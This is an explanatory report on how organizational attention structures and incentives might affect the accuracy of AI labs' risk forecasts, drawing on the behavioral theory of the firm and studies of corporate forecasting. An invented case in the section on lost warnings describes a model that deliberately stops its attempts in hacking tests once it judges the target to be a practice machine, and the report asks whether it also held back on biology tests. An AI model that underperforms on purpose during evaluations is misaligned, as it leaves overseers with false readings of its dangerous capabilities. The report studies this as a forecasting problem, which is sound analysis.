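# Organizational attention structures and the accuracy of AI labs' internal risk forecasts

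## What do AI labs forecast about risk, and how is accuracy measured?

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Before a lab trains, uses or sells a new model, its staff have to predict what the model will be able to do and what harm could follow. For example, they might estimate whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen and, if so, whether the lab's filters would stop that person. Labs use these risk forecasts to decide which protections to build and whether to release a model.

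An organization's attention structure is the set of rules, roles, incentives, meetings and reporting channels that determine which issues its people notice and act on. These structures differ between organizations, and some may produce better risk forecasts than others, but nobody seems to have tested this directly across AI labs. The closest evidence comes from studies of forecasting in ordinary companies and from the labs' own published record. Using either requires knowing what the labs predict and what would count as a correct prediction.

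### Four predictions

The most basic forecast is of what a model still in training will be able to do when it is finished. Labs base this forecast on evaluations, which are sets of tasks that staff give to a model and then score. An evaluation measures the current model, but the forecast is about a later and usually stronger version. Anthropic's first safety policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", a margin to cover a model's growth between rounds of tests. In an October 2024 entry on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind, and that its staff had relied on observation and rough estimates.

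A threshold forecast is a narrower prediction of whether a model will reach a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards under a lab's safety policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them even during development. OpenAI therefore has to forecast whether a model will reach Critical, and it applies extra caution if it expects the model to do so.

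A forecast alone can be enough to meet part of one of Anthropic's thresholds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), models can cross the threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would see without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, and doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

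A rule-out is a lab's judgment that a model has not reached a threshold. A lab can dismiss the danger if a model fails simple tasks that any dangerous model could do, but it learns much less if the model passes, because the real task may be far harder than the test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company means to satisfy Californian and European law, contains the same warning. So when an evaluation becomes saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them, the lab loses its grounds for a rule-out without gaining proof of danger. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

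*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that capability tests measure what a model can do and cannot by themselves measure risk. Safety engineers define risk as some combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Forecasting harm therefore requires assumptions about who would misuse the model, what else they would need and what might stop them. OpenAI reports that it estimates both probability and severity for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model.

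Anthropic expresses many of its harm forecasts in words. It rated the overall risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", and its rating in another assessment was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives a longer chain of ratings, including "very unlikely" for severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" for catastrophic harm from undetected pervasive misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the argument by splitting the risk into types of misalignment and treating each as a product of three terms. Readers who agree that all three terms are "low" can still differ a thousandfold on the product, which is one in a thousand if "low" means one in ten and one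 in a million if it means one in a hundred.

Harm forecasts and threshold forecasts often depend on each other. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers, and that the overall risk from automated research was therefore very low, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an independent group that assesses AI models. But one forecast can be right even if the other is wrong. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

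Labs also forecast that their safeguards and staff procedures will work. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that watch for misuse, and controls that prevent model theft. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard of protection against the production of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but it does not guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting. Forecasts about safeguards are partly forecasts about the lab's own staff, because a safeguard can fail when nobody switches it on as well as when an attacker defeats it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left those filters off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors. Nobody could have found that failure by testing how well the filters recognize dangerous questions.

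### Bias, error magnitude and the Brier score

For forecasts expressed as numbers, two simple measures do most of the work:

- Forecast bias = the mean of (forecast − outcome)
- Error magnitude = the mean of |forecast − outcome|, where the bars mean that the sign is dropped

Bias shows whether forecasts run too high or too low. Error magnitude shows how far off they are, whatever the direction. In an invented example, two labs predict how four models will score, out of 100, on a test of hacking skill.

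| Model | Actual score | Lab A's forecast | Lab A's error | Lab B's forecast | Lab B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | −20 | 55 | −5 |
| 2 | 35 | 55 | +20 | 30 | −5 |
| 3 | 85 | 70 | −15 | 80 | −5 |
| 4 | 45 | 60 | +15 | 40 | −5 |
| **Bias** | | | **0** | | **−5** |
| **Error magnitude** | | | **17.5** | | **5** |

Lab A's forecasts are unbiased but inaccurate. Suppose a score of 50 triggers stronger safeguards. Lab A misses the danger in model 1 and raises false alarms over models 2 and 4, so it gets only one of the four models right. Lab B always guesses five points too low but gets all four right. Once somebody notices this pattern, they can make every Lab B forecast exact by adding five points, but no such correction exists for Lab A.

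Many risk forecasts are probabilities. For example, a lab might state the probability that each of five models will cross a threshold. The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

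| Model | Stated probability | Crossed? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.1 | no | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |

The stated probabilities average 40%, and two of the five models crossed the threshold, so the bias is again zero. The Brier score is 1.76 ÷ 5, or about 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

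Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 20%, the event happens about one time in five. Checking calibration takes far more than five forecasts, and calibration is not enough by itself. A lab that said 40% for every model in the table would match the overall frequency exactly and score a slightly better 0.24, but its forecasts would not identify which models needed guarding.

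The four predictions differ greatly in how easy they are to score. Staff can score a capability forecast within months, when they test the finished model. But OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better tools and prompts. A lab that predicted a score of 60 and measured 60 can therefore still have underestimated the model. To score a threshold forecast, someone has to decide whether the model crossed the threshold, which requires judgment when the threshold is defined in words.

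Harm forecasts are the hardest to check because catastrophes are rare. Suppose one lab puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 50. Even if the second lab is right, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so both forecasts would probably look accurate for a decade. Ziosi and colleagues add that a number can also mislead by making a forecast seem more certain than it is. But later readers can at least check a number.

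### Why the direction of an error matters

An ordinary firm that is too optimistic about its results overestimates sales, so a positive average error (forecast minus outcome) is a fair sign of optimism. At an AI lab, the sign of an optimistic error depends on the quantity being forecast. For example, a lab might expect its filters to stop 95% of dangerous requests when they stop 85%, an error of +10 percentage points. It might expect a model to solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks when the model solves 50%, an error of −30. It might also expect the same model to finish 80% of customers' office tasks when it finishes 60%, an error of +20. All three errors make the lab's position look better than it is, but they average to zero, so pooling them would hide the lab's optimism.

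The consequences of these errors also differ. Overestimating a product loses money and frustrates customers. Underestimating a hazard or overestimating a safeguard can put a dangerous model into use without the protections it needs. Overestimating a safeguard may also persuade staff that they don't need a second line of defense. Too much caution does harm too, because it can delay products or make filters refuse questions from legitimate biologists.

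It is risky to apply findings about ordinary firms' forecasts to AI labs. Evidence that managers overestimate sales does not show that labs underestimate hazards. A model's coding skill helps it sell but can also help an attacker find security flaws, so a lab that is too impressed by its own technology might overestimate both the model's commercial value and its danger. Any inference from company forecasts to lab forecasts has to specify which quantity is being forecast and whether the expected error is an overestimate or an underestimate.

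### Forecasts, goals and precautions

Labs also act on dangers they consider unlikely because missing safeguards can do more harm than unneeded ones. Suppose that unneeded safeguards do 1 unit of harm, missing safeguards do 19, and the model has probability *p* of being dangerous. The expected harm is 19*p* without safeguards and 1 − *p* with them, so adding them is better whenever *p* is above 5%. A lab that followed this rule for models with a 6% chance of being dangerous would guard about sixteen harmless models for every dangerous one. Anyone who read each decision as a forecast of danger would wrongly think the lab alarmist.

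OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a risk threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. On September 1, it reported in *Path to Astra* that further tests had led it to believe that Astra did meet the threshold.

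The August announcement was a precaution, so it should not count as a correct forecast, or as a wrong one had Astra fallen short. "Cannot rule out" is consistent with a probability of 10% or 70%. Given what OpenAI concluded in September, a 10% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.81 and a 70% forecast a score of 0.09. Precautions also make forecasts of harm harder to score. If a lab foresees an attack, adds safeguards and no attack succeeds, the forecast may still have been sound. A usable harm forecast therefore has to state which safeguards it assumes.

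Labs' goals are also distinct from their forecasts, though the two sometimes overlap. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements, which it describes as "not hard commitments" but ambitious, achievable public goals against which it will grade itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) as an "aspirational north star". If a lab misses a goal of this kind, that is little evidence of how well it forecasts. But Anthropic also says it expects to achieve its plans as a company whatever its competitors do, which is a prediction that outsiders can score.

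Scoring a forecast fairly requires a fixed definition of what was forecast, and labs sometimes revise their definitions. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its doubling test referred to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, after readers noted that the earlier text could have meant the productivity of researchers. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. A fair score uses the definition in force on the day the lab made its forecast, since otherwise a lab could turn a miss into a hit by changing the definition.

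## Why would a firm's organization affect what it foresees?

Forecasters can use only what they have noticed, and nobody notices everything. *Administrative Behavior*, a 1947 book by the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon, made this limit central to the study of organizations. People cannot consider every option, every consequence of each option, or how much they would value each consequence. They can be rational only about the part of a problem they consider, and at work their employer largely determines which part that is.

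Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and organizations*, describe two ways organizations direct attention. Senior people make decisions that narrow their juniors' choices, and the division of labor gives each employee a task with only a few things to watch. Both save effort. An engineer who maintains a company's servers does not have to think about its tax return, but could also see evidence of tax fraud and not recognize it. Giving everyone more information does not solve the problem, because a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention", as Simon wrote in 1971.

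### The behavioral theory of the firm

Richard Cyert and James March turned these ideas into a theory of business decisions in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a firm as a coalition of people who want different things, lack full information and settle for results that are good enough, whereas economists had usually treated it as a single decision maker that maximizes profit. The essay *Administrative Behavior: Laying the Foundations for Cyert and March* presents the book as the culmination of work that Simon had begun. Several of the book's ideas help explain why a firm might fail to foresee something.

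Local rationality is the tendency of each department to see a problem through its own task and goals. In 1958 DeWitt Dearborn and Simon found that industrial executives noticed the aspects of a situation that related to their own departments. So even if all its staff are careful, a firm can miss a danger that falls outside every department's task.

Departments' goals also conflict. Factory managers may want steady production while sales staff want to satisfy every customer. Cyert and March argued that firms often leave such conflicts unresolved and pursue one goal first and the other later, which they called sequential attention to goals. This reduces friction between departments, but a forecast made while everyone is focused on one goal may leave out facts relevant to the other.

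Another of their concepts is uncertainty avoidance. Managers try to avoid having to predict the distant future, for example by reacting to problems as they come up or by signing long-term contracts. OpenAI's precautions over Astra had a similar advantage, since the company could add protections before it had determined what the model could do. Reacting to problems as they come up is much more dangerous when the first clear sign of a hazard could be a catastrophe.

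Problemistic search means looking for information only after a failure or a missed target, and only close to where the problem appeared. It can bias a forecast without anyone lying. Suppose a model's true score on a hacking test is 50, but each run gives either 40 or 60 with equal probability. A score above 50 would delay the release, so staff treat a 60 as a problem, run the test again and report the second result, but they accept a 40 immediately. They then report 40 three-quarters of the time and 60 one-quarter of the time. The average reported score is 45, a forecast bias of −5, even though every run was fair.

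Cyert and March also held that people's expectations depend on their hopes and on what they need when bargaining with other departments. For instance, a manager who wants a new machine has a reason to believe a high estimate of the money it will save. Cyert and March had examined expectations in an earlier paper with William Dill, *The Role of Expectations in Business Decision Making* (1958).

### How penalties shape estimates

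Forecasts are not always biased toward what people hope for, however. In the department store that Cyert and March modeled, each department estimated its sales for the next six months. Departments were not penalized for low forecasts, within limits, but a department that forecast too high could be criticized for missing its forecast and also for failing to use all the money it had received because of it. The estimates therefore tended to be too low.

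Cyert and March found that a crude rule predicted these estimates with substantial accuracy. It took the department's sales in the same six months of the previous year and subtracted half the sales from the last month of the previous six-month period. If those figures were $600,000 and $80,000, the forecast would be $560,000. The rule has no term for the state of the economy or for what competitors are doing, so it also shows when the forecasts will fail:

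- If sales stay at $600,000, the forecast is $40,000 too low.
- If sales grow by 10%, to $660,000, it is $100,000 too low.
- If sales fall by 10%, to $540,000, it is $20,000 too high.

With these figures, the forecast is too high only if sales fall by more than about 7%. An analyst who knew the rule and the penalties could have predicted the usual direction of the error before the season began.

*Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation* (Cyert, March and Starbuck, 1961) reports two laboratory experiments that examined the effect of penalties more directly. The first tested whether people estimate costs and sales as though mistakes in one direction would hurt them more than mistakes in the other. Subjects in the role of cost analyst made different estimates from the same figures than subjects in the role of market analyst. They apparently inferred from the role alone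 which mistake to avoid. The second experiment made the incentives explicit and compared estimation within an organization under biased and unbiased payoffs.

Small biases of this kind can add up. Suppose a product sells for $10, costs $6 to make and will sell 1,000 units, for a profit of $4,000. A cautious cost analyst puts the cost 10% too high, at $6.60, and a cautious market analyst puts sales 10% too low, at 900. The profit forecast is then 900 × $3.40, or $3,060, more than 23% too low. A manager who knows both biases can correct for them, but one who accepts the figures as given may cancel a good product.

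In the experiments, unlike in studies of real companies, the researchers could change the role or the payoff while holding the figures constant. But a laboratory exercise leaves out careers, friendships and years of experience with the same colleagues, which could make the biases stronger or weaker.

### The attention-based view

Cyert and March explained a good deal about rules and goals but less about how a particular issue comes to a particular person's notice. William Ocasio addressed this in a theory that management scholars call the attention-based view. *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) defines attention broadly to include noticing, categorizing and interpreting something, and spending time and effort on it. People attend both to issues, such as problems and threats, and to answers, such as projects and procedures that might deal with them. The theory has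 three principles.

**Focus of attention.** Decision-makers' actions depend on the few issues and answers they attend to. Ocasio stresses that this focus helps as well as hinders, since people who concentrate on an issue perceive it faster and more accurately. Jonaityte and Warglien add that considering fewer factors can protect people from seeing patterns in noise. The theory therefore does not imply that a firm would forecast better if everyone in it attended to every issue.

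Situated attention means that what people focus on depends on the situation they are in. Ocasio's evidence comes from field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least where they saw a single piece of litter. Ocasio's explanation is that the lone piece drew their attention to the norm against littering. In a company, the place, timing and agenda of a meeting could have similar effects. Ocasio suggests that a committee is likely to think more about production when it meets in a factory than when it meets at headquarters.

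Structural distribution of attention means that a firm's organization determines which situations people find themselves in, and therefore which issues reach them. In the large American firm that Joseph Bower studied in 1970, managers at different levels defined the same investment decision differently and paid attention to different issues.

Ocasio divides the organization into parts, listed here with invented examples from an AI lab.

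| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Formal and informal principles about how to act and succeed | Staff earn praise for releasing models on time |
| Players | People with the power to influence what others attend to | A chief executive who asks about cyberattacks every week |
| Structural positions | Roles, their duties and their relations to other roles | A team for biological risks, but none for persuasion |
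| Resources | Staff, money and technology | Enough computing power to run each test once |
| Channels | Meetings, reports and procedures | A release meeting with a fixed agenda |

In Ocasio's strict usage, attention structures are the rules, players, positions and resources that determine which channels exist and who takes part in them. Counting channels as part of the structure is simpler, because a meeting's agenda also directs attention. Players can influence a channel from outside, as in Ocasio's example of a chief executive who influences the board committee that sets executives' pay without belonging to it.

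Later work made the theory less static. In *An Attention-Based Theory of Strategy Formulation* (2005), Ocasio and Joseph described strategy as the product of many loosely and tightly connected channels, with several centers of attention and no single objective. In *Attention to Attention* (2011), Ocasio distinguished the perspective people bring to a problem, their sustained engagement with it, and their selection of what to address. In 2018, Ocasio, Tomi Laamanen and Eero Vaara gave more weight to communication. In their account, people come to engage with an issue by talking and writing about it, so the wording of a warning could matter as much as its route through the firm.

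*Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024) surveys further revisions to that view. Timo Vuori argues that emotions affect how strongly and how long people attend to an issue. A study of the telecommunications company Ericsson found that staff revived or reinvented channels that a top-down restructuring had disrupted, so the org chart may be a poor guide to where information travels. Other researchers now study the quality of attention as well as its direction, asking whether it is stable over time, rich in detail and shared across the firm.

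### How a lab could lose a warning

An invented case shows how these mechanisms could work together. A lab will add stronger safeguards if an upcoming model succeeds in more than half of its attempts to break into test computers. A tester runs 200 attempts, and the model succeeds in 60 (30%). The tester then reads the records of 14 of the 140 failures. In six of those 14, the model found a weakness, wrote that the target looked like a practice machine, and stopped.

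If the same share held for all 140 failures, 60 of them would be weak evidence of the model's ability. The true success rate could be anywhere from 30%, if the model would have failed those attempts anyway, to 60%, if it would have succeeded in all of them. The people who decide on the release need to know about this uncertainty, but the warning could get lost at any of several points before it reaches them.

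The tester might never see the odd failures because scoring has become routine, the screen displays only totals, and four more tests are due by Friday. Testers also have little reason to read the records of failed attempts if the lab rewards them for finishing tests. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom pointed out in 1991 that paying people more for one task draws their attention away from others.

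A tester who does notice the problem has to report it on the lab's form, which has one box for scores and another for software faults, so the tester describes it as a software fault. Following the form may even be sensible. In a mathematical model by Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos, people who see that circumstances have changed may still follow the standard procedure if their colleagues have little attention to spare, because acting alone would put them out of step.

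The report goes to an engineer, who makes the practice machine more realistic for the next round of tests and closes the case. By the standards of the job, the engineer has succeeded. But the score of 30% remains uncorrected, and nobody checks whether the model also held back on the biology tests, because the fault showed up in the hacking test.

The head of evaluations then writes a summary for the release meeting. A score of 30% is below the trigger, so nothing seems to need investigation, whereas at 55% several people would have read the records. The summary also has room for only one number. If it gave a range of 30% to 60%, people would argue about what the model can do, so the head of evaluations writes "30%" and mentions the fault in an appendix.

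At the meeting, managers have an hour for twelve items, and the tester is not there. They gave safety their full attention last month, when they approved the testing plan, and this month they are concentrating on the launch. Repeating the test would take a week of computing time they have promised to another team. One manager reads the appendix, but hopes the model is safe to release and finds it easy to believe the engineer has dealt with the problem.

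Even a fairly reliable chain loses many warnings. If a warning has an 80% chance of surviving each of these five stages, it has only a 33% chance (0.8^5) of influencing the decision. If the tester can also write directly to the meeting, and that route independently works 80% of the time, the chance that at least one message gets through rises to about 87%. But if 40 testers use the direct route every week and each message takes 15 minutes to discuss, the managers need ten hours a week to discuss them all. Someone then has to choose which messages the managers see, and that person can lose a warning too.

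### Does the theory predict errors in advance?

A lost warning is easy to explain after the fact. If the managers had caught the problem, the same theory could have explained their attention as the result of a well-designed meeting. Ocasio acknowledges part of this difficulty, calling the theory preliminary and its mechanisms very general, and also counts it as an advantage that the theory can explain both why firms change and why they stay the same. A theory compatible with either outcome makes no prediction until someone specifies which structures should lead to which outcome.

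Doubts about the wider approach are older. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon recalled that prominent economists, including Milton Friedman, had placed this kind of research outside economics, and that Edward Mason had questioned whether it had contributed much to economic analysis. Brielmaier and Friesl later reviewed 173 articles on the attention-based view and described the research as "complex and incoherent". *Where to Search?* (2018) criticizes most studies of problemistic search for using goals so broad that missing them gives a firm no particular reason to search in one place over another.

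The choice of cases is another problem. Joseph and colleagues describe a synthesis of 80 case studies covering 42 crises. These cases can show how people missed a danger, but not how often firms with the same meetings and reporting lines avoided one. People in any large organization probably miss warnings every week, and most of those warnings are about problems that would never have occurred.

Comparisons between firms that face the same event are more informative. Mack, Cho and Yi, whose work Joseph and colleagues summarize, studied American banks from 2002 to 2010, which included the mortgage crisis. They found that banks whose top managers had paid focused and consistent attention were better able to break with past practice by reducing their exposure to real estate loans. This supports the theory, but the study measured how banks responded, not how well they forecast. The managers may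 also have paid attention because they already expected trouble. Joseph and colleagues say researchers still need better ways to identify what attention causes, and Jonaityte and Warglien note that very few have run experiments on attention in organizations.

There is also less evidence about accuracy than one might expect. Starbuck and Mezias (1996), in *Opening Pandora's Box*, urged researchers to study how accurate managers' perceptions are, since both managers and researchers depend on them. Bromiley (1987), in *Do Forecasts Produced By Organizations Reflect Anchoring and Adjustment?*, looked for the common tendency to start from a familiar number and adjust it too little, and found that biases differed between organizations. The way each was organized could explain this, but so could differences in staff, industry or luck. Rodolphe Durand later tested more directly whether a firm's attention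 predicts its forecast errors.

The theory works best when researchers know the routine or the penalty beforehand. From the department store's rule, they could work out both the forecast and the likely direction of its error, and Cyert and colleagues stated their hypotheses before they looked at the estimates. Computer models allow the same kind of test. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* compared simulated firms that differed in only one routine to see whether their prices, costs and profits also differed.

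The theory suggests predictions about AI labs that outsiders could write down in advance. If staff are penalized for delaying a release but not for underestimating a hazard, their hazard forecasts should be too low on average. If a lab rewards a separate team for finding dangers, that team's forecasts should be higher, and perhaps too high. Problemistic search implies that staff will repeat a test more often when the score is just above a threshold than when it is just below. If a lab's records showed that staff repeated tests equally often in both cases, and the lab still underestimated its models, something other than selective retesting would have to be the cause.

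## Which kinds of firm forecast well?

A firm's attention structure can affect its forecasts only if some firms are reliably better forecasters than others, not just luckier. Makadok and Walker (2000), in *Identifying a distinctive competence*, treated forecasting as a company skill and looked for it among money market funds, which lend out investors' cash for short periods. They argued that case studies cannot establish what causes such a skill, because such studies are retrospective, cover few firms and tend to feature companies that have already succeeded.

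Money market funds are convenient for studying forecasting because managers reveal their forecasts when they trade. A manager who expects interest rates to rise will hold loans that mature soon, so that the fund can lend again at the higher rate. *The Forecasting Ability of Money Market Fund Managers and its Economic Value* tests managers' foresight using these trades and shows that the funds' combined portfolio could make managers look skilled even if none of them had significant skill. Individual errors can cancel out in the total, so a good record for a whole industry does not show that any firm in it forecasts well.

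### Illusion of control and attention in French manufacturers

Durand (2003), in *Predicting a firm's forecasting ability*, studied why some French manufacturers forecast better than others. The study tests two firm-level characteristics, illusion of control and organizational attention. Illusion of control is an exaggerated belief that the firm's own actions determine the outcome. Durand measured organizational attention by a firm's relative investment in market information and in employee capability. Both attention measures track what Ocasio calls resources, but not who attends which meeting or what staff earn praise for, so the study tests only part of the attention-based view.

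Firms with a strong illusion of control had a more positive forecast bias. For example, a company that believes its advertising determines its sales might forecast them from its own advertising plan and give little thought to competitors.

Firms that invested relatively more in market information had less positive bias and smaller errors. This investment also weakened the effect of illusion of control. As a hypothetical example, a strong illusion of control might raise the average forecast from 2% too high to 8% too high among firms that know little about their market, but only from 1% too high to 3% too high among firms that know a lot. Perhaps staff can use information about orders, prices and competitors to question management's confidence.

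Firms that invested relatively more in employee capability had a more negative bias, and in most of the observed cases their errors were also larger, which Durand had not expected. Capable staff may think of more ways for a plan to go wrong and cut their forecasts too far. Or the forecasts may have been reasonable for an ordinary workforce, and a better-trained one then beat them. In that case, training would have improved the firms' results without affecting the forecasters' judgment.

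Durand controlled for effects in both directions, which matters because a company whose forecasts keep coming true may start to believe that it controls its market. But firms chose how much to spend on market research, so those that bought a lot may differ from their competitors in other ways that help them forecast.

### Does better information improve forecasts?

Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning the information at random. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (2025), collected quarterly sales forecasts from more than 6,000 American firms over five years and checked them against a payments company's records. The forecasts were too optimistic and too precise, and they contained predictable errors.

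The researchers then ran four randomized trials. Greater use of data made forecasts less noisy and less overprecise, and higher rewards for accuracy reduced overoptimism. Both changes improved accuracy moderately. Training in forecasting and encouragement to think through different contingencies had no effect.

This fits Durand's results fairly well, since in both studies information helped and investment in people's abilities did not. But the match is loose, because a lesson in forecasting is much narrower than a workforce's capability, and the American sample included many small firms.

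Cassar and Gibson (2008), in *Budgets, Internal Reports, and Manager Forecast Accuracy*, used a compulsory Australian government survey in which 3,618 firms with fewer than 200 employees forecast their annual revenue and later reported the actual figure. Firms that prepared both budgets and internal accounting reports were about 11.8% more accurate than firms that prepared neither, after adjusting for differences such as size, age, industry and how erratic their revenue was. On a forecast of $1 million, that would reduce the average error from about $150,000 to $133,000. Budgets alone made a difference of less than 2%, which could easily have been chance.

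The gains in accuracy appeared only among firms with unpredictable revenue. A shop that sells about the same amount every year can forecast from memory. After Cassar and Gibson controlled for the other factors, neither formal strategic or business plans nor the decision maker's years of experience predicted accuracy. The forecasts were confidential, so managers had no reason to aim low the way the departments in Cyert and March's store did. The average signed error was close to zero.

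Regular reports are one sign of organized management. *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025) measured management more broadly, using official British surveys of more than 20,000 firms in 2017 and 2020. Each firm received a score between 0 and 1 based on its answers to 12 questions about how it monitors performance, sets targets and rewards staff. It also forecast its own sales revenue and the country's economic growth.

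The average error in turnover growth forecasts was 17.4 percentage points. A firm at the 90th percentile of management scores had an error 3.46 points smaller than a firm at the 10th percentile, a difference equal to 20% of that average. For forecasts of national growth, the difference was only 0.28 points, or 4.7% of the average error. The surveys do not show why the gap was larger for turnover, but a firm's own records probably contain more information about its customers than about the national economy. Bloom and colleagues found the same general pattern in a 2021 version of the paper that used only the first survey.

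They describe these results as correlations, and most of the variation in turnover errors remained unexplained. One survey followed the Brexit vote and the other came during the pandemic, and the average firm turned out to be too pessimistic. Well-managed firms expected faster growth, which made them more accurate. If most firms had expected too much growth, the same optimism could have made well-managed firms less accurate.

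Companies can also plan explicitly for what might go wrong. Ittner and Michels (2016), in *Risk-Based Forecasting and Planning and Management Earnings Forecasts*, studied 85 listed American firms that answered a survey by the insurance broker Aon. The questions covered how each firm identified and measured its risks and whether it used the results in budgets, investments and strategy. Ittner and Michels compared the answers with the errors in the firms' public annual earnings forecasts, across 211 firm-years.

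A one-standard-deviation increase in the sophistication of this planning was associated with errors 16.1% smaller than average. Firms that used probability distributions or similar models, instead of one or a few single figures, had errors smaller by 0.204% of the share price, or about 27% of the average error.

The same planning scores were unrelated to forecast errors in 2005–2007, before most firms had probably adopted these methods, so it is less likely that the careful planners had always been better forecasters. But each firm answered the survey only once, usually through a risk manager who had a reason to think well of the firm's risk management. Public earnings forecasts also may not match what managers believe, because managers may skew them to help sell shares or avoid lawsuits.

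More planning does not always improve forecasts. Ittner and Michels cite experiments in which people who identified more risks became more overoptimistic, and note that detailed scenarios can create an illusion of control. *Forecasting and Planning*, a review of psychological research, also warns about redundant information. Ten reports that repeat the same sales figures may make a manager more confident without making the forecast more accurate.

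### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters also misjudge how wrong they might be. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) asked American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, to predict the return of the S&P 500 over the next year. Each gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If they had judged these chances correctly, the return would have landed between the two figures about 80% of the time. Across more than 13,300 forecasts between 2001 and 2011, it did so only 36.3% of the time.

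The executives' ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, whereas the equivalent range for actual past returns was 42.2 points. If returns follow a bell curve with that historical spread, a 14.5-point range centered on the curve would contain the outcome only about 34% of the time. Narrow ranges alone could therefore explain most of the failures, even if the executives' central guesses were sound.

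The executives lowered their worst-case figures when markets were turbulent, but not by enough, and outcomes fell outside their ranges most often in those periods. Those who gave too narrow a range for the stock market also did so for their own companies' projects.

This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because all the executives were predicting the same index over 40 overlapping one-year periods. Those periods included the financial crisis, and the executives' ranges would probably have captured more outcomes in a calmer decade. Even in the least volatile quarters, however, only 59% of outcomes fell inside the ranges. Ben-David and colleagues also cite a Japanese study that used 50 years of surveys and found similar miscalibration among chief executives.

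Factory managers make the same mistake about their own output, according to research by Lindsey Gallo, Eva Labro and James Omartian described in UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Forecasting fails* (2025). A US Census survey asked 24,000 factories to forecast their shipments 18 months ahead, including their most pessimistic and optimistic scenarios. The outcome fell outside that range for 43% of factories, with 23% shipping less than their lowest estimate and 20% shipping more than their highest. Managers at companies with several plants gave more precise forecasts but missed by an extra 4.7 percentage points, possibly because they compete for headquarters' money and certainty helps them get it.

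But confidence can be justified. The well-managed British firms expressed less uncertainty about their turnover and also made smaller errors. After adjusting for other firm characteristics, uncertainty differed between the 10th and 90th percentiles of management by only 3.3% of the average. Ittner and Michels likewise found that firms with more sophisticated risk planning published narrower ranges, except where they used probability distributions, which may have led them to consider more of the extreme outcomes.

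### The person in charge and the lucky guess

Forecasting skill may also belong mostly to individuals. *Forecasting Ability, Firm Welfare and Managerial Skill* examines the earnings forecasts of 525 American firms between 1993 and 2010 and measures how consistent their errors are. By this measure, Lab B in the earlier example is perfectly consistent because it always guessed five points too low. Among executives who changed employers, differences between chief executives accounted for close to half of the variation in consistency that the analysis could explain. The firm's contribution could not be reliably distinguished from chance.

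This challenges the idea that forecasting is a competence of the firm, but earnings forecasts may be a special case. The paper argues that a company can maintain only a few core competencies, so it will probably rely on a skilled executive for a task that is secondary to its business. A fund that makes its money by predicting interest rates has more reason to build the skill into the organization. By that logic, if an AI lab regards risk forecasting as secondary to building models, its forecasts could depend heavily on a few people.

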